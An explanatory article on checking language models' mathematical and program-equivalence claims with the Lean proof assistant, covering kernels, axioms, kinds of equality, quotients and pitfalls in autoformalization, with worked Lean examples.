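# Verifying a language model's claims of equivalence and correctness with formal proof

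## What a model asserts and what a proof checker establishes

To prove a claim formally, people write the claim and its proof in an artificial language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and Agda, do the checking. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to check programs. Large language models have given formal proof a further use, because they produce technical claims faster than people can check them. A model may assert that a theorem holds, that two programs behave identically, or that a rewritten optimization problem has the same solutions as the original. A proof assistant can settle many such assertions, but only after someone has translated them into formal statements, and its results apply to those statements rather than to the model's original wording.

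The examples below use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean is the most widely adopted proof assistant.

### Why a fluent argument is weak evidence

When a language model writes a proof in ordinary prose, nothing guarantees that each line follows from the ones before. A reader has to judge that, and the quality of the writing is a poor guide. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared in public. About 30 specialists then refereed the 39 resulting proofs, much as they would for a journal. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that needed minor revisions at most. Where the proofs failed, they tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail but pass quickly over the hardest step,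 sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that does not contain the result. This pattern is especially bad for readers, who most need the detail at the hardest step.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument unsound, even though every later step is locally valid and nothing looks wrong on the surface.

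Models also sometimes claim to prove false statements when asked to. For *BrokenMath* (2025), researchers altered problems from 2025 competitions to make the statements false, had experts refine them, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best performer at the time, accepted the false premise in 29% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but even if errors are rarer, a reader can't tell from a convincing text alone whether its proof is wrong.

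A second model can help check a claim, but its verdict is another opinion. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 models against expert grades on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found considerable room for improvement even in the strongest. With a proof assistant, according to Lean's introductory textbook, every inference and every step of a calculation must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules."

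### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Programmers use types to classify data, so `3 : ℕ` means "3 is a natural number". The Lean textbook extends this notation to logic. If `P` is a proposition, `t : P` means "t is a proof of P". A proof of "P implies Q" is then a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author declared, which can be done mechanically.

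The complete expression is the proof term. For the rule "if P implies Q, and P holds, then Q holds", the term is `fun f p => f p`, which applies a proof `f` of the implication to a proof `p` of P. Terms for substantial theorems are very large, and people rarely write them by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are commands that build parts of the term automatically. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows that Lean's `#print` command can display the term after a tactic proof.

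Lean's kernel, a small program, decides whether the term is valid. It infers the term's type and compares it with the type in the theorem, allowing for computation and the unfolding of definitions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the resulting division of trust, known as the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be however complicated or buggy, because the kernel checks only what the search produces. A faulty tactic, or a language model that hallucinates a lemma, yields a term that fails the check. The kernel is software too, and Lean (2026) shipped a repair to it in July, but it is far smaller than a language model and so leaves much less to trust.

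Most Lean users import Mathlib, the community library, and can cite any of its theorems by name in a new proof. In July 2026, Mathlib held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions, according to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

Every proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new axiom, and every statement follows from a false one, including `1 = 0`. Lean therefore tracks which axioms each proof uses, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. According to the Lean manual, readers should expect at most three standard ones: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The same command reveals unfinished proofs. An author without a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will continue with a warning. Lean records the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`, which appears in the list even if the proof depends on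 the `sorry` only through a chain of several lemmas.

### From claim to verdict

Checking a claim involves four stages. A model asserts something in ordinary language or code. A person or a model writes that claim as a formal statement. A person, a model or an automated search supplies a proof. The kernel then checks the proof against the formal statement and returns pass or fail.

The kernel covers only the last of these stages. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces this path for the problem collections that researchers use to test theorem-proving models, and treats only the kernel's check as trusted. The source of a proof does not matter, because the kernel rejects bad proofs, but it does not catch errors from the earlier stages. The original claim can be wrong, as when one collection gave the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables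 swapped, which careful translation cannot fix. Translation can also introduce errors. Across five widely used collections and their variants, the audit found 398 defects that Lean could certify, such as statements with a counterexample and statements whose assumptions contradict each other.

### One claim proved, one refuted

Take two claims that a model might make in the same breath. The first is that a natural number n is even exactly when n² is even. Here it is in Lean, with a proof, in a file that begins with `import Mathlib`:

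```lean
theorem even_iff_even_sq (n : ℕ) : Even n ↔ Even (n ^ 2) := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact h.pow_of_ne_zero (by decide)
  · intro h
    cases Nat.even_or_odd n with
    | inl he => exact he
    | inr ho => exact absurd h (Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mpr ho.pow)
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `theorem` introduces a result, and its name, `even_iff_even_sq`, doesn't affect the meaning. `(n : ℕ)` makes n an arbitrary natural number, including zero. The conclusion follows the colon after the parentheses. Mathlib defines `Even n` to mean that n = r + r for some r. The symbol `↔` means "if and only if", and `n ^ 2` is n squared.

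Everything after `:=` is the proof, and `by` means it is built with tactics. `constructor` splits the `↔` into its two directions, and a dot marks the proof of each.

In the forward direction, `intro h` assumes that n is even and names that assumption `h`. Then `exact` supplies a finished proof of the current goal, using `pow_of_ne_zero`, the Mathlib lemma that an even number raised to any nonzero exponent is even. The exponent here is 2, and `by decide` proves by computation that 2 is not 0.

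In the backward direction, `h` is the assumption that n² is even. `Nat.even_or_odd n` proves that n is even or odd, and `cases … with` splits the proof into those two cases. Each case starts with a bar `|`, and its proof follows the arrow `=>`. In the left case (`inl`), `he` is a proof that n is even, which is the goal. In the right case (`inr`), `ho` is a proof that n is odd, and `ho.pow` proves that n² is odd, because powers of odd numbers are odd. `Nat.not_even_iff_odd` is the equivalence of "not even" and "odd", and `.mpr` applies it from right to left to prove that n² is not even. This contradicts `h`, and `absurd` proves the goal because any statement follows from a contradiction.

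The other claim is that n is divisible by 4 exactly when n² is. It has the same form and sounds just as plausible, but it is false because 2² = 4 is divisible by 4 and 2 is not. One refutes the claim in Lean by proving its negation.

```lean
theorem four_dvd_claim_false : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, (4 ∣ n ↔ 4 ∣ n ^ 2) := by
  intro h
  have h2 : 4 ∣ 2 := (h 2).mpr (by decide)
  exact absurd h2 (by decide)
```

The new symbols are `¬` for "not", `∀` for "for every" and `∣` for "divides". Lean treats "not P" as "P implies a contradiction", so `intro h` assumes the whole false claim as `h`. `h 2` applies it to the number 2, and `.mpr` uses the equivalence from right to left. `decide` confirms by arithmetic that 4 divides 2², so under the assumption 4 also divides 2, and `have` stores that conclusion as `h2`. In the last line, `decide` computes that 4 does not divide 2, which contradicts `h2` and finishes the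 proof.

One direction of the false claim is true, since 4 divides n² whenever it divides n. The converse fails when n is 2, 6, 10 or any other even number that is not a multiple of 4. The pattern "d divides n exactly when d divides n²" holds for every positive d without a repeated prime factor, such as 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, so a model could check several of these divisors and wrongly conclude that the pattern also holds for 4.

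### Proved, refuted, undecided

A formal statement P is proved once the kernel accepts a proof of P, and refuted once it accepts a proof of ¬P. If the axioms are consistent, no statement can be both. Until the kernel accepts either proof, P is undecided, meaning that the search has not yet settled whether P is true.

A failed proof does not show that a claim is false. The even-square theorem is true, but Lean reports an error if its whole proof is replaced with `by decide`, because that tactic works by evaluating a statement and this one covers infinitely many numbers. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that alternates between informal reasoning and Lean, with a separate step to address whether a rejected proof comes from false mathematics or from a correct argument badly written in Lean, since the rejection alone does not show which. Some true statements have no proof at all, a consequence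 of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Miranda (2026) recalls in *Asking the Right Question*.

How many claims stay undecided depends heavily on the subject. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao organized, considered every ordered pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked whether the first implies the second. *Lecture 6* reports that by April 2025 the project had proved or refuted all 22,028,942 implications in Lean. Open research questions are harder to settle. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that models given 200 randomly sampled conjectures offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs over three passes, which leaves at least 75 conjectures with no answer either way. Language models reviewed the answers and rejected some of them. No kernel checked the answers, so by a proof assistant's standard the rest of the conjectures are undecided too.

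### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The Lean manual tells users to distinguish the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". The kernel checks whether the proof is valid, but someone else has to judge whether the statement means what the model originally claimed.

In the divisibility example, changing only `ℕ` to `ℚ`, so that n ranges over rational numbers, turns the refuted claim into a theorem. Every rational number is 4 times a rational number, so "4 divides n" and "4 divides n²" are always true and therefore equivalent. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this theorem, but it would be wrong to report that Lean had confirmed the model's claim about whole numbers.

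Miranda is optimistic about this remaining work. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement is short, so a person can read the statement and let the kernel check the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes roughly this approach. An AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers reviewed the statements against their original results.

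But to understand a statement, a reader must also check the definitions it uses. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes a hypothetical library in which `IsPrime p` means that p is prime and greater than 3. The library could contain a correct proof that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, and a reader who trusted the name would miss that 2 and 3 are exceptions. When enough definitions build on one another, nobody can read them all. Assumptions need the same attention. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), some Lean files assume geometric facts that Mathlib cannot yet express, stating them as named hypotheses of the theorem. This is legitimate and openly labelled, but it makes the result conditional on those facts, and `#print axioms` will not list the hypotheses because they are part of the statement.

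Mismatches of this kind are common when models write the statements. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested one system and found that Lean accepted 87.2% of its formal statements as well-formed. Two language models judged whether the statements were faithful to the original, and only 57.7% were approved by both.

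## The kinds of sameness a proof assistant distinguishes

To translate "these two things are equivalent" into Lean, a person has to choose among several relations that support different conclusions. If two expressions are definitionally equal, either can replace the other without proof. If two types are equivalent, their elements have been matched one to one, but the matching may not preserve order, arithmetic or other structure that people care about. The relations below are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, and each example assumes a file that begins with `import Mathlib`.

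### Equal by computation

Definitional equality is the strictest relation that still lets two expressions look different. The kernel establishes it by computing and by unfolding definitions, and the author of the proof contributes only the word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. (`example` states a theorem without naming it.)

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

This works because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, using two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The kernel can apply the first rule whatever n is.

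Neither rule applies to 0 + n, because the variable n is not visibly 0 or visibly one more than something. So `rfl` fails on 0 + n = n, even though it succeeds on 0 + 7 = 7 and on every other particular number. The general statement needs induction:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

In the `zero` case, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which holds by computation. In the `succ` case, we have a number k and the hypothesis `ih` that 0 + k = k, and the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. `congrArg Nat.succ ih` adds one to both sides of `ih`, giving (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. Lean accepts this as a proof of the goal because 0 + (k + 1) computes to (0 + k) + 1.

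The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* lists the steps the kernel may take: applying a function to its argument, replacing a name with its definition, replacing a local variable with its value, and running a recursive definition on a value whose outermost form is known. The kernel also treats `fun x => f x` as `f`, and a pair rebuilt from its own two components as the original pair. *Definitional equality*, a chapter on implementing the test, explains that existing kernels avoid unfolding everything at once because that would be too slow. If one side uses a definition with 12 layers beneath it and the other a definition with 10, the kernel unfolds the deeper one and checks whether the two sides now match.

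Definitional equality also decides which types match. `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers below n:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (i : Fin (n + 0)) : Fin n := i
example (n : ℕ) (i : Fin (0 + n)) : Fin n := Fin.cast (Nat.zero_add n) i
```

A value of type `Fin (n + 0)` already has type `Fin n`, but converting a value of type `Fin (0 + n)` to `Fin n` requires `Fin.cast`, which takes a proof that 0 + n = n. The Lean Language Reference gives another example, a function `LengthList` that computes a type from a number. Lean accepts two strings as a `LengthList String 2` but rejects them as a `LengthList String 5`.

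Lean has no formula stating that two expressions are definitionally equal, so nobody can assume it as a hypothesis or prove that it fails. A successful `rfl` is the only sign of it. Definitional equality also depends on how the definitions are written. If Lean's addition worked by recursion on the first number, 0 + n = n would hold by definition and n + 0 = n would need induction. A model's claim that two things are "the same by definition" is therefore about a particular library as much as about the mathematics.

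### Equal by proof

Propositional equality, written `a = b`, is an ordinary statement that may need an ordinary proof. Once someone has proved it, anything true of a is true of b:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) (ha : Even a) : Even b := by
  rw [h] at ha
  exact ha
```

Given a proof `h` that a = b, the tactic `rw [h] at ha` replaces a with b in the hypothesis `ha`. Most everyday claims of equality are of this propositional kind. Every definitional equality gives a propositional one through `rfl`, but some propositional equalities, such as 0 + n = n, are not definitional.

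Proofs often use both kinds of equality. *Notes on Lean* proves that n + 1 = m + 1 implies n = m by using a function `pred` that subtracts one. Applying `pred` to both sides of the assumption takes a proof step, but `rfl` is enough to show that `pred (n + 1)` is n and that `pred (m + 1)` is m.

For functions, equality depends only on inputs and outputs. If f x = g x for every x, then f = g. This principle is function extensionality, and the tactic `funext` applies it. An example in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, compares the function that returns n with the function that returns 0 + n:

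```lean
example : (fun n : ℕ => n) = (fun n : ℕ => 0 + n) := by
  funext n
  exact (Nat.zero_add n).symm
```

`funext n` reduces the goal to n = 0 + n for an arbitrary input n, and `.symm` reverses the library's 0 + n = n to prove it. The two functions are therefore equal, but not definitionally equal. Participants in that discussion thought that, without any axioms, provable equality would probably imply definitional equality, at least for expressions with no free variables.

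Under function extensionality, insertion sort and merge sort are equal as functions on lists of numbers. This equality does not depend on speed or memory use, so the claim "these two programs behave the same" may need a stronger statement than `f = g`.

### Equivalent statements

Two propositions are logically equivalent, `P ↔ Q`, when each implies the other. `propext`, one of Lean's three standard axioms, turns such an equivalence into an equality between the propositions, as the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* explains. The principle is propositional extensionality. Here it is applied to the even-square theorem from the previous section:

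```lean
example (n : ℕ) : Even n = Even (n ^ 2) :=
  propext (even_iff_even_sq n)
```

After proving `P ↔ Q`, a user can replace P with Q inside a longer statement, just as they can replace a number with an equal one.

The price is that all true statements become equal. Here is 2 + 2 = 4 "equal" to the statement that there are primes beyond any bound:

```lean
example : (2 + 2 = 4) = (∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p) :=
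  propext ⟨fun _ => Nat.exists_infinite_primes, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

The angle brackets hold a proof of each direction, and each proof ignores its assumption (the underscore) because its conclusion is true without it. Logical equivalence alone is therefore too weak to show that two theorems have the same meaning, although *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) scores machine translations of theorems by proving this equivalence in both directions.

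### Equivalent types

For collections of things, the counterpart of `↔` is type equivalence, `A ≃ B`. An element of this type packages a function from A to B, a function from B to A, and proofs that each undoes the other. Mathlib has one between the integers and the natural numbers, and `.symm` reverses it:

```lean
def natInt : ℕ ≃ ℤ := Equiv.intEquivNat.symm

#eval natInt 3   -- -2
```

`#eval` runs the function, and the text after `--` is a comment with the result. The function sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, and so on through all the integers, so ℕ and ℤ are equivalent as bare sets.

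As ordered sets they are not. Mathlib writes `≃o` for an equivalence that preserves order, and Lean can prove that none exists here:

```lean
example : IsEmpty (ℕ ≃o ℤ) := by
  refine ⟨fun e => ?_⟩
  have h : e 0 ≤ e (e.symm (e 0 - 1)) := e.monotone (Nat.zero_le _)
  rw [e.apply_symm_apply] at h
  omega
```

The proof assumes that such an equivalence `e` exists. Applying `e.symm` to `e 0 - 1` gives a natural number `n` that `e` sends to `e 0 - 1`. Since `0 ≤ n` and `e` preserves order, `e 0` is at most `e 0 - 1`. `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, derives the contradiction.

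No equivalence between ℕ and ℤ can preserve addition either, because 1 + (−1) = 0 in ℤ, but two nonzero natural numbers never add up to 0. ℕ is not a ring, since every element of a ring has a negative. A model's claim that two structures are "equivalent" or "isomorphic" can be checked only once someone lists the operations that the map must preserve.

Equality of types is a poor substitute for the other kinds of sameness. A translator who writes `=` between two types has usually picked a statement that Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute, such as ℕ = ℤ.

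### A truth or a tool

`ℕ ≃ ℤ` and "an equivalence between ℕ and ℤ exists" look interchangeable in English, but Lean puts them in different places. `Type` contains data types, such as `ℕ`, `Bool` and `ℕ ≃ ℤ`. `Prop` contains propositions, including the bare claim of existence:

```lean
theorem natInt_exists : Nonempty (ℕ ≃ ℤ) := ⟨natInt⟩
```

A value of type `ℕ ≃ ℤ` converts natural numbers into integers and back, for example 3 into −2 and −2 into 3. A proof of `Nonempty (ℕ ≃ ℤ)` establishes only that such a value exists. According to the Lean Language Reference, any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable, Lean erases propositions from compiled programs, and proofs cannot be used to build data except in special cases. The axiom `Classical.choice` yields an equivalence from `natInt_exists`, but Lean cannot run that equivalence, and no theorem establishes where it sends 3. Lean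 also rejects `theorem natInt : ℕ ≃ ℤ` because a theorem must state a proposition, so `natInt` above begins with `def`.

The difference matters when a model claims that two file formats or two database schemas are equivalent. An engineer who plans to migrate the data needs the pair of conversion functions themselves, and a proof that they exist would be of little help.

### When a computed test disagrees with equality

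Programs usually compare values with `==`, which runs a test and returns a `Bool`, either `true` or `false`. The proposition `x = y` belongs to `Prop` and need not have a procedure for deciding it. Mathlib relies on this. As *Type and Equality* points out, it defines a set of elements of α as a function from α to `Prop`, so a set can exist without an algorithm for testing membership.

For natural numbers, `==` and `=` always agree. For floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computer hardware uses, they do not. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN, "not a number", and the standard for floating-point arithmetic makes every comparison `==` with NaN false:

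```lean
def nan : Float := 0.0 / 0.0

#eval nan == nan                           -- false
example : nan = nan := rfl

#eval (-0.0 : Float) == 0.0                -- true
#eval 1.0 / (-0.0 : Float) == 1.0 / 0.0    -- false
```

In Lean, `nan` fails the computed equality test `==` against itself, while the proposition `nan = nan` is trivially true. The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* explains that positive and negative zero pass the test even though they are distinct values, and that dividing 1 by them gives opposite infinities. In a 2022 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro used that difference to prove in Lean that −0 ≠ 0, contradicting an axiom another user had added. He noted that Lean's designers deliberately did not register `==` on floats as a way of deciding `=`.

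A model that compares the outputs of two numerical programs with `==` can report a mismatch when both return NaN, and a match when one returns 0.0 and the other −0.0.

Lean's logic now includes a model of basic floating-point arithmetic, so `rfl` can prove some facts about floats, such as 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0. The model doesn't cover the sine function, so `rfl` cannot prove that the sine of 0.0 is 0.0. The tactic `native_decide` can run compiled code to prove that comparing the two values returns `true`, but it adds an axiom recording that the proof relies on the compiler.

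### Ignoring a difference on purpose

Sometimes a claim says that two things are the same apart from a difference nobody cares about. On a clock, 14 and 2 are the same hour. Lean expresses this with a setoid, a type together with an equivalence relation, meaning one that links every element to itself, works in both directions and carries over through chains:

```lean
def clock : Setoid ℕ where
  r a b := a % 12 = b % 12
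  iseqv := ⟨fun _ => rfl, fun h => h.symm, fun h₁ h₂ => h₁.trans h₂⟩

example : Quotient.mk clock 14 = Quotient.mk clock 2 :=
  Quotient.sound (show 14 % 12 = 2 % 12 from rfl)
```

`r` relates two numbers when they leave the same remainder on division by 12, and `iseqv` proves that this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. In the setoid, 14 and 2 are related but still different numbers. `Quotient` builds a new type in which related elements become equal, and `Quotient.sound` proves that equality.

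Lean can safely treat related elements as equal because anyone who defines a function on the quotient must prove that it gives equal results for related elements, as the Lean Language Reference's *Quotients* explains. For example, if numbers that differ by a multiple of 12 are related, as on a clock, a function can test whether a number is even, since adding 12 never changes the answer, but it can't test whether a number is divisible by 5, since 10 is and 22 is not. A bare setoid does not enforce this requirement, and automation built for equality does not work on its relation.

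The same construction gives the integers. A pair of natural numbers (n, k) stands for n − k, and two pairs (n₁, k₁) and (n₂, k₂) are related when n₁ + k₂ = n₂ + k₁. Both (4, 7) and (1, 4) stand for −3, since 4 + 4 = 1 + 7. Negation swaps the two numbers of a pair, and a short proof shows that the swap respects the relation.

Quotients change only propositional equality. The pairs (4, 7) and (1, 4) are provably equal in the quotient, but the kernel will not establish this by computing. An alternative is to represent each integer by a single pair, allowing only pairs in which at least one number is zero. Both pairs then become (0, 3), and comparison is easy. The Lean Language Reference warns that not every quotient has such a construction.

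Quotients are also where function extensionality comes from in Lean. As a comment in Lean's source explains (the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) quotes it), many similar systems have to assume the principle as an axiom. Lean derives it in four steps:

1. Relate two functions when they agree at every input, and form the quotient.
2. If f and g agree everywhere, `Quot.sound`, the axiom behind `Quotient.sound`, makes their images in the quotient equal.
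3. Define a map from the quotient back to ordinary functions, by evaluating at each input. Related functions have the same values, so this is allowed.
4. Apply the map to both images. Equal inputs give equal outputs, and the outputs compute to f and g, so f = g.

The last step depends on a computation rule that puzzled Broshi (2025) in *Definitional equality with quotient types*. When a user puts a function into a quotient and then evaluates it at 0 through the quotient, `rfl` alone proves that the answer is the function's value at 0. Participants in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025) observed that Lean could have assumed function extensionality and built quotients from it, but the quotients someone constructed that way did not compute.

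### When proofs carry no information

Lean treats any two proofs of one proposition as definitionally equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance:

```lean
example (p : Prop) (h₁ h₂ : p) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl
```

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so nothing can depend on which proof of 2 + 2 = 4 a user supplies, even if the proofs take completely different routes. Rocq's ordinary `Prop` does not have this rule built in, though users can add it as an axiom. Since 2019, Rocq has also had a separate kind of proposition, `SProp`, for which the rule is built in, as in Lean.

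Proof irrelevance is convenient, but it helps make the kernel's test for definitional equality non-transitive. In rare cases, the kernel accepts a = b and b = c by `rfl` but rejects a = c by `rfl`.

Lean justifies some recursive functions with a proof that their argument cannot keep shrinking forever. An example in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for programs that check Lean proofs, uses such a function, f, which takes a number and a proof of this kind. The kernel can unfold a call to f only if the proof is spelled out far enough to show its outermost constructor.

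- In `f 1 a`, the proof `a` is only an assumption, a variable with nothing inside to inspect, so the kernel cannot unfold the call.
- In `f 1 b`, the proof `b` establishes the same fact as `a` but shows its constructor. By proof irrelevance `a` and `b` are the same, so the kernel accepts `f 1 a = f 1 b`.
- The kernel can unfold `f 1 b` to some result r, so it accepts `f 1 b = r`.
- Asked directly whether `f 1 a = r`, it answers no.

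The direct comparison doesn't mention `b`, so to accept it the kernel would have to come up with `b` itself, choosing from all the proofs of that fact one that happens to unfold. It also can't unfold `f 1 a` regardless, because, as the Lean Kernel Arena notes, each step makes the expression larger and the process never ends. In the November 2026 results, 34 of 36 checkers rejected the direct comparison, one ran out of time and one declined the test. A similar failure arises with quotients of propositions, where the Lean Kernel Arena reports that a checker would have to supply a representative itself.

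The formal rules in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) make definitional equality transitive, at least when all the expressions have the same type. The kernel only approximates this relation, which is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers correctly. Some comparisons send the computation into an infinite loop, so Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. It can still check all of Mathlib within this limit.

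This causes little trouble for someone verifying a claim. The test errs here by rejecting a true equality, and propositional equality remains provably transitive, as Jason Rute pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022). A user who supplies the middle expression can prove a = b and b = c separately and combine them to get a = c. But a failed `rfl` is no evidence that two expressions differ.

### Could equivalent types simply be equal?

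Lean's `propext` axiom makes equivalent propositions equal. Homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics, does the same for types. Under its univalence principle, equalities between types A and B correspond exactly to equivalences between them, and converting a value along an equality applies the corresponding equivalence. A theorem about one representation of the natural numbers, such as unary, therefore carries over to an equivalent one, such as binary.

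Lean cannot add this principle, because Lean's equality is a proposition and so has at most one proof. The type `Bool` shows the conflict. There are two equivalences from `Bool` to itself, one that leaves both values alone and one that swaps them:

```lean
def swapBool : Bool ≃ Bool where
  toFun := not
  invFun := not
  left_inv := fun b => by cases b <;> rfl
  right_inv := fun b => by cases b <;> rfl

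example (ua : (Bool ≃ Bool) → (Bool = Bool))
    (ua_cast : ∀ (e : Bool ≃ Bool) (b : Bool), cast (ua e) b = e b) :
    False := by
  have h₁ : cast (ua (Equiv.refl Bool)) true = true :=
    ua_cast (Equiv.refl Bool) true
  have h₂ : cast (ua swapBool) true = false := ua_cast swapBool true
  have h : true = false := h₁.symm.trans h₂
  exact absurd h (by decide)
```

The assumption `ua` turns each equivalence into a proof that `Bool = Bool`. The function `cast` moves a value along an equality of types, and by the assumption `ua_cast`, moving a value along an equality from `ua` gives the same result as applying the equivalence. Moving `true` along the equality from `Equiv.refl`, the equivalence that changes nothing, therefore gives `true` (`h₁`), while moving it along the equality from `swapBool` gives `false` (`h₂`). But Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the two results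 must be equal too, which gives the contradiction `true = false`.

Homotopy type theory can assume univalence because it lets two proofs of an equality differ. In Cubical Agda, a mode of the Agda proof assistant, univalence is a theorem with computational content, so moving a value along an equality obtained from univalence runs the conversion between the two types. For most claims a model makes, neither Lean's foundation nor Cubical Agda's is more correct. But "A equals B" is a stronger and stranger statement about types in Lean than in Cubical Agda, and a proof in one system may have no direct counterpart in the other.

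### The mathematician's equals sign

Working mathematicians use `=` more freely than these distinctions allow. In *When Is One Thing Equal to Some Other Thing?* (2007), the number theorist Barry Mazur starts with the fact that one mathematical object can be presented in many ways. He presents category theory's answer, which is to work with isomorphisms instead of insisting on strict equality. Isomorphisms are the maps that preserve all the relevant structure, and ideally exactly one such map fits.

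In *Grothendieck's Use of Equality* (2024), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has led large formalization projects in Lean, describes the trouble this causes. Alexander Grothendieck's founding texts of modern algebraic geometry use `=` between rings that are only canonically isomorphic. For example, given a ring R with elements f and g, one can enlarge R by adding an inverse for f and then one for g, or by adding an inverse for the product fg in a single step. Mathematicians treat the results as the same ring, but in Lean they are different types. When Buzzard and colleagues formalized schemes, the central objects of the subject, they proved a lemma about one construction, then found that it did not apply to a ring built another way. They restated the lemma for every ring that has the defining property of such an enlargement, however it is built, and Mathlib now works this way.

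Experts can usually fill in the isomorphisms that the informal habit leaves out. But Buzzard complains that "canonical" has no agreed definition, so a proof assistant cannot check whether an isomorphism is canonical. The word can also hide a real choice. For example, two constructions of the complex numbers have two isomorphisms between them that fix the real numbers, one matching i with i and the other matching i with −i. An argument that uses one in one place and the other elsewhere can get a sign wrong. Univalence would make it legitimate to write an equals sign between the two constructions, but the choice would remain because each isomorphism would give a different equality.

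A model trained on mathematical prose is likely to reproduce the same habit. If it describes two objects as "canonically isomorphic", the formal claim should specify the map and the property that singles it out.

### From English phrases to formal relations

The English wording of a claim rarely determines which relation is meant, so a translator has to look at how the claim will be used. If the next step replaces one expression with another inside a formula, the claim must be an equality, or a looser relation with a proof that the formula respects it. If the next step converts data, the claim must come with the functions that do the conversion. The table gives the usual readings.

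| Phrase in the claim | Likely meaning | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| "identical by definition" | definitional equality | `a = b`, with `rfl` as the whole proof |
| "equal", "always the same value" | propositional equality | `a = b` |
| "interchangeable" everywhere | propositional equality | `a = b` |
| "interchangeable" for one purpose F | F gives the same result for both | `F a = F b` |
| "the same function" | equal outputs for all inputs | `∀ x, f x = g x`, and so `f = g` |
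| "equivalent" conditions | logical equivalence | `P ↔ Q` |
| "equivalent" sets, "in one-to-one correspondence" | type equivalence | `A ≃ B` |
| "isomorphic" ordered sets | equivalence that preserves order | `A ≃o B` |
| "isomorphic" rings | equivalence that preserves + and × | `A ≃+* B` |
| "some isomorphism exists" | a proposition, with no map to use | `Nonempty (A ≃+* B)` |
| "canonically isomorphic" | a named map with a property that singles it out | `e : A ≃+* B`, with a theorem about `e` |
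| "the same up to" some difference | a chosen equivalence relation | `a ≈ b`, or equality in a `Quotient` |
| "they compare equal" | a computed test | `(x == y) = true` |

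## Turning a claim into a formal statement

Besides choosing the right relation, the translator must give every variable a type, write out every assumption, and find or build a definition for each object in the claim. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does it. *Lecture 6* distinguishes two tasks that share the name, writing a statement and proving a statement that is already fixed. The kernel checks only the second, so a mistranslated statement can compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed, without anyone noticing the error.

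### How the meaning changes

Suppose a model claims that subtracting b from a and then adding it back gives a. In Lean, the truth of this depends on a type that the English never mentions:

```lean
example (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a := by omega

example : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 2 3) (by decide)

example (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a := by omega
```

The claim that a − b + b = a holds for the integers but can fail for the natural numbers. They contain no −1, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, which makes 2 − 3 + 3 equal 3 instead of 2. In general, a − b + b over ℕ is the larger of a and b. The last version adds the hypothesis b ≤ a, which makes the claim true and which a mathematician would probably leave unsaid. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited benchmark collections and got 796 automatic warnings about subtractions that might fall below zero, though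 some come from overlapping versions of one collection and some are harmless.

Subtraction is one example of a wider convention. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib defines a value where ordinary mathematics has none. Division by 0, the logarithm of 0 and the square root of a negative real number all give 0, and the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix. In *Beyond Compilation*, an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated the textbook fact that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the textbook's assumption that the matrices are invertible. The formal statement is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity.

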